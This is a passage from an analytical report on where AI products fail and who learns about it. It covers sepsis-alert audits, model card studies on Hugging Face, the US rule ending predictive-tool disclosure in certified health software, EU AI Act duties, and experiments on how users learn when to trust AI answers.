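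An error in output that looks normal draws no complaints or overrides if nobody checks it, and monitoring misses it unless the correct outcome enters the records. The best way to find such errors is to check a random sample of cases in which nothing seemed to go wrong. At Michigan, Epic's first sepsis model raised no alert in about 31,500 hospital stays, but the patient had sepsis in 1,709 of them. A doctor who reviewed 100 of these stays at random would have found about five missed cases. Some teams in Pan and colleagues' study do something similar. They send experts a random share of the answers that a language model graded with high confidence, as well as those it graded with low confidence.

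### Missing tools or missing incentives

Practitioners may do so little systematic testing because they lack good tools, or because nobody rewards them for finding faults. The first explanation has the most support for language-model products, where developers struggle to trace a bad answer to its cause. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues complained that academic evaluation frameworks had never been tested on real products. Another said they had to build a separate set of tests to find out which of six components was at fault.

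Some teams knew about their products' problems before release, so better tools would not have helped them. Incentives better explain why they released the products anyway. Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees reported that building models led to publications and jobs, while careful work on data went unrewarded and clients were reluctant to pay for it. Hopkins and Booth found that start-ups used accuracy figures to satisfy investors, which gives a company little reason to collect difficult cases that would lower its score.

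Neither explanation fits the experiment with the room-recognition model well. Participants needed no tool to see that web photographs differ from a blind person's snapshots, and they had no investors or deadlines. Many may never have learned to ask where the data came from. Sambasivan and colleagues heard that university courses tend to use clean, ready-made datasets and teach little about collecting data. Interviewees may find it easier to blame their employer's priorities than gaps in their own training, so interviews could overstate the importance of incentives.

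Among hospitals using predictive models, 61% tested them for accuracy but only 44% tested them for bias. Money clearly matters, since hospitals with higher margins test more, but it doesn't easily explain this gap. A hospital that has tested accuracy already has the predictions and outcomes it needs to test for bias, and breaking them down by age or sex takes little extra work. Some hospitals may have had too few patients in the smaller groups for a useful answer, but others probably didn't make bias testing a priority.

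## Written disclosure of limits and the dispute over requiring it

Developers who tell customers in writing where a model performs poorly usually do so in a model card, which also covers the model's intended use, training data and test results. Most developers decide for themselves whether to publish a card and what to put in it. Since January 2025, makers of certified American health software have had to disclose this information about their predictive tools, but a new federal rule ends that requirement on 28 December 2026.

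### What a model card should contain

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their template asks for the model's intended and out-of-scope uses. It also has a section for "factors", meaning the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect how well the model works, and another for test results broken down by those factors. A developer who filled in both sections would list the model's slices and their error rates. The paper's sample card, for a smile detector, did so and showed that when the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups.

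Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, later adopted the format. Its template includes sections called "Out-of-Scope Use" and "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". But developers can leave such sections out, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

Developers also rarely describe the factors that make a model more or less accurate. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten real model cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. All ten explained the quality of the model's data, training or results, but the researchers found few useful descriptions of these factors. The sample should have favoured good cards, because five came from a list that earlier studies had praised and the other five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face.

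### How often developers describe limits

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest figures. The study covered the cards of the 500 most-downloaded sentiment analysis models on Hugging Face. These models judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Four people checked each card for 39 items, giving partial credit for information that was incomplete or in the wrong section.

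| Item | Cards with no information |
|---|---|
| Training data | 68% |
| Direct use | 85% |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 96% |
| Out-of-scope use | 99% |

Only about 20 of the 500 cards mentioned any limitation, and about five ruled out any use.

Other researchers have reported much higher figures. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards for many kinds of model. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checked the cards of 18 popular models. Chae and colleagues searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

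| Study | What counted | Share of cards |
|---|---|---|
| Kadasi and colleagues | Any information on bias, risks and limitations | 4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Any mention of out-of-scope uses | About 60% |
| Wu and colleagues | Keywords for intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |
| Chae and colleagues | Any safety-specific content | 75% |

For out-of-scope uses alone, the figure ranges from 1% to about 60%. Strict marking probably doesn't explain the low figure, since the annotators gave partial credit. The choice of models matters more. Kadasi and colleagues found 1,207 sentiment models, and the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of the downloads. At least 400 of the 500 cards they inspected therefore belonged to models that almost nobody used. But even if all 20 cards that mentioned limitations belonged to the top 100, about 80 of those popular models had cards that mentioned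 none.

The 18 cards Wu and colleagues checked came from an unusual group of models. The researchers removed new models, small models and models with fewer than two likes, then sampled from the top 10% of the rest, or about one in 400 of all the models on the site. A card passed if it contained keywords on any of the four topics, so a card that described an intended use but no limits would pass. With only 18 cards, the 95% interval for the share that pass is 44% to 84%.

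Chae and colleagues searched for keywords on a wide range of dangers, including computer security and chemical weapons. A warning that a model could help someone make a weapon is useful, but it doesn't help a hospital find out where the model's answers are wrong. Only 183 of the 500 cards mentioned harmful bias or related problems. Many safety sections contained only general disclaimers, such as that the model may produce harmful content, and didn't describe any tests or observed failures. Buyers can do little with statements this general. Mamirov and colleagues also found that cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

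Developers have several reasons to write so little. Mamirov and colleagues point out that good documentation takes staff time, can reveal commercial secrets, and brings little reward when nobody checks it. Developers also leave some information out deliberately. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented.

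### Reported scores and independent tests

Accuracy figures are also less informative than they look. Kadasi and colleagues ran the sentiment models on three public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news. About 60% of the cards gave no score that could be compared with the results. Of the models whose cards did, about 88% performed worse on these datasets than their cards reported.

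The researchers conclude that 88% of developers overstate their models' performance, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Almost none of the cards named the data behind the score, so the researchers could not repeat the original tests. A model that scores 0.90 on hotel reviews may score much lower on tweets, even if its developer reported the 0.90 honestly.

The gap was larger on 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly about politics in Asian countries. The average F1 score was 0.41, compared with 0.74 on the cards. Random guessing among three equally common labels would score about 0.33. The comments were hard for people to label too. The four students who labelled them reached an agreement score of 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

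A buyer can't tell from a score alone whether it comes from an easier test, a different definition of success or exaggeration. Epic's figures for its first sepsis model looked much better than the University of Michigan's partly because Epic had defined sepsis differently. In a more serious case, the attorney general of Texas settled with a health-care AI company in 2024 over false claims about its products, according to the California Department of Justice. To judge a score, the buyer needs to know at least where the test cases came from, how many there were, and how the developer decided which answers were right.

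### The American rule on predictive tools

In December 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced what it called the first transparency requirements of their kind for AI in certified health software. Its Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to HHS (2023), certified software supported the care given by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors.

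*ONC HTI-1* required developers to disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool. It defines a predictive tool as a function that uses AI or machine learning to produce a score, recommendation or alert about a particular patient, such as a sepsis alert. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had to make the facts available by 31 December 2024, in plain language and either on screen or through a link. The facts included who built and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training and test data, and whether it used demographic information. They also included known risks, validation, performance and maintenance plans.

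Coverage was uneven from the start. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* quotes ONC as saying it had dropped a proposal that software should clearly indicate when information about another company's tool was unavailable. A user who found no information about such a tool might therefore not be told why.

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the duty began, ONC proposed to end it, and took comments until 27 February 2026. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule, issued on 26 October 2026, removes only 14, but it still ends the model card requirement. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers no longer have to display the facts, keep them up to date, or meet the programme's requirements for managing the tools' risks.

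The removal takes effect on Monday 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC's rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), sets the date at 60 days after publication on 28 October, which would be Sunday 27 December. A few of the rule's other changes take effect on 1 January 2027. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that the agency planned for the change to decision-support tools to take effect with the rule rather than in January.

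### Who reads the cards

ONC mainly argued that the intended readers don't use the cards. In its proposal, which California's letter quotes, ONC wrote that "most clinical users lack the time or technical background" to engage with the information. It added that there was no public evidence of any doctor, nurse or administrator looking up, recording or changing any of the 31 facts.

The claim about clinicians is plausible, since a nurse who gets a sepsis alert has little reason to look up who funded the model. HHS invited this criticism by describing the cards in its 2023 announcement as a source of information for clinical users.

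Several commenters on the proposal replied that the real readers are the teams that buy AI products, set hospital policy on them and check their safety. Nonalgorithmic makes the same argument. These teams are small and may read a card only once, so low readership doesn't show that a card had little effect. Suppose 1,000 nurses and doctors receive an alert, but only three people, all on the purchasing committee, read its card. If the committee learns from the card that nobody tested the model on children and keeps it off the children's ward, the card has protected the children there.

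This reply doesn't fully answer ONC, whose claim covered administrators as well as clinicians. Nobody seems to have published data on how often purchasing committees open the cards or what they do afterwards. Software companies could probably compile some from their own records, but ONC cites none in the quoted argument and California cites none in its reply.

California offered evidence that people want the information. Health-care providers told its inquiry that they needed clear and complete facts from vendors. In March 2025, the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others, surveyed its members, and about 90% of the more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. The coalition also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. But people who join such a group are likely to care about transparency already, and they can rate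 it as important without ever reading a card. The trial in 36 health systems is more relevant, though California didn't report in its letter whether the cards changed any decisions there.

Download counts on Hugging Face offer a little indirect evidence about whether anyone reads model cards, but they can't settle the question. Among the sentiment models, those with fuller cards tended to have more downloads (a correlation of about 0.6). Wu and colleagues found that the typical card had about 450 words for heavily downloaded models and 230 to 240 for unpopular ones. Chae and colleagues found no such link within their 500 most-downloaded models. Where there is a link, users may prefer models with good cards, or developers may write better cards once a model becomes popular.

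The evidence for removing the cards from clinicians' screens is stronger than the evidence for ending the duty to write them. ONC could have dropped the display requirement and still required developers to give hospitals the same facts before a purchase.

### Benefits, uneven coverage and cost

ONC also argued that the benefits it had expected from disclosure had not appeared. It knew of no research showing that the 31 facts had helped health-care organisations evaluate AI or use it effectively. California cited no such research either, and replied that strong support among providers was a reason to continue, but that support isn't evidence that the cards work. The lack of studies is only weak evidence that they don't, because in less than a year few hospitals would have had time to choose a product with the help of a card, install it and measure the results.

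A third argument concerned fairness between companies. Makers of certified software complained to ONC, correctly, that other technology companies could sell similar health tools without the same duty. California answered that certification is voluntary and works as a mark of trust, so companies that want it can reasonably be held to a higher standard. It also warned against lowering requirements to match the least regulated firms. ONC's programme covers only certified software, so the agency could not easily have extended the duty to everyone else.

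Supporters of the rule argue that it will help innovation because developers will spend less on compliance and more on products. HHS estimates that the rule will save $1.55 billion in total, or about $108 million a year. That figure covers the whole rule, including 14 abolished criteria, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost. California argued that disclosure can help innovation by making hospitals more willing to adopt a product and test results easier to share.

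Some of the work will also move to hospitals. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care, requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics. The 31 facts included the use of demographic data, so without them a hospital will have to ask the developer. If 300 hospitals use the same alert, its developer may have to answer 300 differently worded questionnaires unless it continues to publish the card voluntarily.

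According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. But many tools inside health-record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For these, hospitals have only the non-discrimination rule, which is of little use if a model performs poorly on scans from an older machine.

A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. TechTarget reports that the American Hospital Association, whose members include many of the buyers, also disagreed with the proposal. The hospitals' position matters because ONC was partly arguing that people in hospitals had no use for the information.

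### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American rule did, because it regulates data quality and what the deployer does with the information as well as disclosure. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as AI medical devices that need an assessment by an outside body.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
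|---|---|---|
| 10 | Developer | Use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and look for biases and gaps |
| 13 | Developer | Give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known or foreseeable limits |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works |

Article 10 also requires developers to consider the place and setting where people will use the system. For a sepsis alert, this might mean checking whether the training data includes children and small hospitals. The check matters because a duty to disclose known limits can reward developers for not looking, since a developer that has never tested its model on children has no bad results to report.

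Article 13 comes closest to requiring a list of weak domains. The instructions must describe circumstances that could affect the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. "When appropriate" leaves the developer some discretion over which results to break down by group. The article doesn't set a minimum number of test cases for each group, so a deployer could receive a reassuring figure based on very few people.

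Article 26 requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative, and to keep any system logs they control for at least six months. A hospital could use those logs to find out which patients and machines the errors come from, provided it also records the correct diagnoses.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A European hospital that buys an AI medical device in December 2026 therefore can't yet rely on Article 13 for a statement of the device's limits, although older medical device rules already require instructions for use.

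### What a contract can replace

An American hospital that wants the 31 facts after December can ask for them in its purchase agreement. Nonalgorithmic recommends this, and advises hospitals to require them again each time the model changes. The contract can also be more specific than the federal list. For example, the hospital could demand the miss rate for patients under 18 and the number of cases used to calculate it, a silent trial before it pays, and prompt notice of failures at other hospitals. It can withhold payment if the vendor doesn't provide the answers, a remedy that a voluntary model card doesn't offer.

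However, a contract works best for buyers with lawyers, technical staff and enough business to influence a vendor. NACHC (2026), which represents community health centres, told ONC during the same consultation that its members often depend on outside vendors to meet federal software requirements and lack technical staff. It was commenting on the proposals as a whole, but a clinic in that position would also struggle to negotiate over test results or interpret them. *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, June 2026) reported that the health sector had asked the government for help evaluating AI tools.

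Contracts also tend to keep information private. A Medicare pilot called WISeR uses AI from six vendors to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the pilot's first three months, the agency that runs Medicare sent demands to four of the vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The agency did not announce the demands, and the public found out about them because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

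According to Nonalgorithmic's account of those records, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the total rose to 84% after people reviewed the rest. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. The 58% isn't an error rate, because a system may be designed to send doubtful cases to a person, but another buyer considering the product would want to know it. A private hospital's records are usually harder to obtain than a federal agency's.

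Without a standard list, buyers may also find it hard to compare products. One vendor might report an AUROC for all adults, while another reports the share of cases caught in intensive care. Hospitals could reduce this problem by agreeing on a common set of questions, and the 31 federal ones are an obvious place to start.

Free models often involve no negotiation. Of the 500 open-weight models that Chae and colleagues studied, 61.4% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let people use a model for almost anything. Only 21.2% of the model cards referred to an acceptable use policy, a list of things users may not do. Such policies may not be legally binding unless users agree to them, and American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. The policies also restrict users and don't require developers to disclose anything.

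Even a hospital with a strong contract can't obtain test results that don't exist. A vendor that builds on another company's language model may be unable to describe that model's training data. Other facts, such as how many patients develop sepsis before Epic's alert can give a usable score, exist only in the hospital's own records.

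## What end users believe about where a product fails

End users who never see a model card still form beliefs about when a product is right. A student may trust a chatbot on history but not on arithmetic, and a nurse may learn to ignore alerts on one ward. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe such a mental model in its simplest form as a function that gives each case *x* one of two values:

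m(x) = trust or don't trust

Here *x* includes only what the user can see. A radiographer knows which machine took a scan, for example, but not which features of the image the model relied on.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Suppose a radiographer uses the scan-reading model on 100 scans, 50 from the older machine and 50 from the newer one. The model correctly reads 30 of the scans from the older machine and 48 from the newer one.

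| The radiographer trusts | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 22 | 0 |
| Only answers on newer scans | 2 | 30 |
| Only answers on older scans | 20 | 48 |
| No answers | 0 | 78 |

Users over-rely on a model when they accept its wrong answers and under-rely on it when they reject its right ones. A radiographer who stops trusting the model's answers on older scans has to read 50 scans by hand to avoid 20 errors. This is worthwhile if avoiding one error is worth more than the effort of two and a half readings. The radiographer can't avoid both kinds of mistake by judging from the machine alone, because the model is right on most of the older scans.

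Someone with the mental model in the third row has noticed that the machine matters but has its effect backwards, and does almost as badly on errors as someone who trusts everything. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as an economic problem. A product can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't find where it is reliable.

### Learning a pattern of errors

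Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test how well people learn where an AI fails. Boxes move along an assembly line, and the player decides whether each one is defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommends an answer. Accepting it earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if Marvin is wrong. The player can instead press a button that computes the right answer but earns nothing. The researchers chose the defective boxes at random, so players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves but could learn which kinds of boxes Marvin got wrong, such as those with small circles.

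If Marvin is right 80% of the time, accepting every answer earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per box, the same as accepting none. A player who knows exactly where Marvin fails earns an average of 3.2 cents per box.

Players generally improved with practice. One player's Marvin failed on small circles. The player first learned to reject its answers on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and only later realised that colour was irrelevant. Players scored higher when all the errors fit one pattern (such as red squares) than when they fit two (such as red squares and small circles). They generally scored lower when the boxes had more visible features, which gave them more possible patterns to consider.

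The researchers also varied how consistent the errors were. In some versions, Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the boxes that fitted the pattern and never on others, and the share of players making the best choice rose during the game. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the boxes that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, and the share stayed close to half. Real products usually fail outside their weak domains too, though less often. The scan reader, for example, fails on 40% of older scans and about 4% of newer ones.

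People are probably worse at spotting where a product fails at work than they were in the game, because players learned the right answer after every box, while a nurse may never find out about a case that an alert missed. The researchers recruited 25 people for each version and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless participants, but this may also have removed some who tried and failed to find the pattern.

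A correct mental model can also go out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran the game for 150 boxes and replaced Marvin halfway through with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. Players did better than with no update when the new version introduced no new errors, but worse when it failed on boxes the old one had got right, because they had to learn a new pattern.

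Ordinary retraining often introduces new errors. The researchers trained simple models to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new model was right on only 40% of the cases the old one had got right. Few real updates add this much data. Still, if a developer changes a chatbot's prompt every week, its weak domains may change faster than users can learn them.

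### Errors in blood-vessel videos

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 58 people who already knew their task. They were volunteers on Stall Catchers, a website where the public helps Alzheimer's researchers by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood in each one is flowing or has stalled.

Participants first worked alone and then with a simulated AI assistant that was right on 75% of the videos. Each participant got one of three versions of the assistant, which differed only in the kind of error they made. The table covers one stage of 40 videos, half of them stalled.

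| Version | "Stalled" answers that were right | "Flowing" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Misses few stalls | 19 of 28 | 11 of 12 |
| Raises few false alarms | 11 of 12 | 19 of 28 |

In the two unbalanced versions, nine of the ten errors were of the same kind. Participants could have learned a simple rule, such as accepting "flowing" and double-checking "stalled". They had a stage of 40 videos to learn it, and they saw the right answer after each one.

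Even so, participants' results in the final stage, where they no longer saw the right answers, suggest that many had not learned when to trust the assistant.

| Group, by accuracy alone | Participants | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 51% | 67% |
| Middle | 33 | 68% | 74% |
| High | 9 | 88% | 88% |

The weakest group improved a great deal but still scored below the 75% it would have reached by accepting every answer, so its members must have rejected too many correct answers. In the middle group, 11 of the 33 members did worse with the assistant than without it.

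The middle group improved most with the version that missed few stalls, rising from 70% to 80%. Participants in general were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could more easily catch that version's false alarms. This result comes from only eight people, but it suggests that users can sometimes use their own skill at the task to correct a product's errors, even without an accurate idea of where it fails.

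### Expecting one general ability

People seem to expect an AI that is good at one thing to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose language models that scored close to the people in the comparison on each topic.

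One third of the participants never learned the true scores. On average, they expected the AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12 and another person to beat them by 0.8. The rest saw the true scores after every set. Their estimates improved over the first four to six sets and then changed little. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above people who had done equally well.

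Participants formed separate estimates for each topic, but the estimates differed too little from one another, especially for AI. With the less accurate systems, disappointing results led people to lower their estimates for all four topics, including two where they had already been too pessimistic. People also expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, although the actual correlations were similar for both.

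This habit makes weak domains hard to notice. Suppose an AI scores 10 out of 12 on cities and 4 on mathematics. Someone who expects about 7 on both will check too many answers about cities and too few about mathematics, even though their estimate of the average is right.

The language models in this study are old, and the participants were online workers answering trivia questions, not professionals using a familiar tool. A nurse with years of experience with one alert might do better, though few nurses receive a score sheet by topic after every dozen cases.

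### Generalising from a single answer

Nobody can try a general-purpose language model on every task, so people try a few questions and guess about the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function:

b(x | x′, f)

It is the probability a person gives to model *f* answering question *x* correctly, after seeing its answer to another question *x′*.

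A more capable model can produce more errors in use if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Given 100 questions of each of the three kinds, the first model gets 100 right and the second gets 200. But a user may correctly conclude that the first model can do only arithmetic, give it only the arithmetic questions, and get no wrong answers. The same user may conclude that the second model is good at mathematics in general, give it all 300 questions, and get 100 wrong answers.

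To see how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 examples covering 79 tasks from two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, participants kept their original estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs.

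BERT learned to predict these changes fairly well (AUC 0.81). Its predictions suggest that a wrong answer affects people's beliefs more often than a right one (46% of the time versus 32%). They also suggest that a wrong answer to an easy question makes people doubt the model on hard ones, while a right answer to an easy question has little effect on their beliefs.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of human beliefs to score eight language models, all released by the end of 2023. For each question, the score is

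y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is the estimated belief that it will be right. The score rewards trust in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The weight α is higher when errors are more costly, and it corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). For a threshold of 99%, α is 99. The researchers rescale the total so that perfect foresight scores 1.

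| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| StripedHyena Nous (7B) | 0.495 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Llama-2 (13B) | 0.499 | 0.395 | 0.386 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

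GPT-4 ranks first when errors have minor consequences and last when they have very serious ones. This ranking is the basis for the claim that a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it.

The reversal is much smaller than that claim suggests. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers dominate the score, so it is close to the average doubt people would have had about the questions each model got wrong, which was a little under 40% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. GPT-4 got only some of the 500 sampled pairs of questions wrong, so a difference of 0.013 could easily be chance. Also, no participant actually chose questions for any of the eight models.

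A more reliable finding is that people would have given the models around a 60% chance of being right on questions the models got wrong. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on newer models. Vafa and colleagues note that how people generalise may also change as they learn more about language models, so a repeat would need new participants as well as new models.

### Mistakes on easy tasks

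People may generalise badly because they assume that what is hard for a person is hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success on a problem was almost unrelated to how many people failed it. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers.

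In a second experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw the result each time.

| Kind of problem | People's success rate | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best policy for participants was to use the AI only for the hard problems. But when the AI had a name and a typing animation, 34% ended up using it for the easy ones too, presumably because they assumed that an AI that could solve hard problems could also solve easy ones. Only 15% did so when the AI appeared as a plain "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that people expect an AI to have one general level of ability.

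A similar assumption can make people reject a good product. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some useless answers from a real parenting chatbot that usually gave very useful ones. Some participants saw answers that misunderstood the question as a person might, while the rest saw answers that were equally useless but stranger. For example, if the question was which car seat to buy, the first kind of answer might explain where to install one, and the second might give advice on baby food. Of those who saw the stranger answers, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

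Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did not find the same aversion to errors on easy tasks, though they had expected to. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

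| Failures seen | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | $0.27 |
| 3 of 10 | $0.24 |
| 5 of 10 | $0.21 |

More failures led to lower bids. But people who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid only about a cent less than those who had seen them on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The average bid also fell by only 6 cents when the tool's chance of success fell from 90% to 50%, although the expected reward fell by 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may also have worried about making mistakes themselves, which would have kept bids low in every group.

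Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind odd errors as long as they can see the pattern. Calculators, for example, have very uneven abilities but don't confuse people. In this experiment, failures on the simplest or most complex diagrams were easy to spot. The two studies also measured different things. Dreyfuss and Raux found effects on beliefs and on interest in a chatbot, and Anthis and colleagues also found that easy failures had a small effect on how useful participants expected AI to be. The comparison of average bids doesn't show whether people learned to avoid the diagrams on which the tool failed.

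### How users read a language model's confidence

A language model could help users by signalling which answers are doubtful. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much of this information people get from ordinary answers. Participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which users don't normally see.

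| Model | AUC of internal probabilities | AUC of users' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users were only slightly better at spotting errors than guessing, which would score 0.5. On the multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors.

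Participants thought an answer was least likely to be correct when its explanation began with "I am not sure", more likely when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and most likely when the explanation was confident. When the researchers selected the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, these estimates became more accurate. Participants' own answers did not improve, probably because few of them knew enough to correct a doubtful answer.

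Speakers of different languages can interpret the same intended level of certainty differently. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, told GPT-5 mini to express four levels of certainty in its answers, then asked native speakers of seven languages to judge how sure the AI seemed. Compared with speakers of the other languages, Italian and Hindi speakers read the least certain answers as more confident, and Japanese speakers read the most certain answers as less confident.

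Some of this difference may come from the phrases GPT-5 mini chose in each language, not from the readers. Seven to ten people judged each answer, and each typically gave a range of more than 20 percentage points, so even one reader doesn't attach an exact number to a phrase like "probably". Reading the model's statement correctly also doesn't help much if the statement is unreliable. Terranova and colleagues found that confidence stated as a number had the worst calibration of the four measures they tested, and that calibration was better in English than in the other languages.

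More detailed warnings can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment in which people made decisions with a language model's help. Marking uncertainty word by word made them agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Showing uncertainty about relations within an answer led them to click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

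Records of real conversations give a rough idea of how often people question an answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. Expressions of uncertainty tended to go with more questions and more disputes. But users may have checked other answers elsewhere without mentioning it, and the researchers did not determine which answers were wrong, so the records can't show whether people questioned the answers that were wrong.

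Users' opinions of a product also depend on what they read before trying it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports an experiment in which 162 people completed three tasks with GPT or Claude models. Participants read a description of the model's abilities, but it sometimes described a stronger or weaker model than the one they were using. Their evaluations reflected the description more than the model's performance. A misleading product page could therefore continue to influence users even after they have a fair amount of experience with the product.

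### How far developers and users are apart

To measure the gap directly, researchers would ask a product's developer and its end users to estimate its error rate in the same domains, then compare both sets of estimates with test results. Suppose the true error rate on scans from the older machine is 40%, the developer estimates 38%, and radiographers estimate 10% on average. The developer is off by 2 percentage points and the radiographers by 30. No published study appears to have made this comparison for a real product, so the general size of the gap is unknown. There is also little research on users alone. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies compared how different patterns of errors affect people's understanding of an AI.

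The closest substitute is Steyvers and colleagues' comparison of users' judgments with models' internal probabilities, which developers can read but users usually can't. At telling right answers from wrong ones, users had only 33% to 41% of the models' advantage over guessing. But the comparison covers single answers, not domains, and a developer who could read the probabilities might never look at them.

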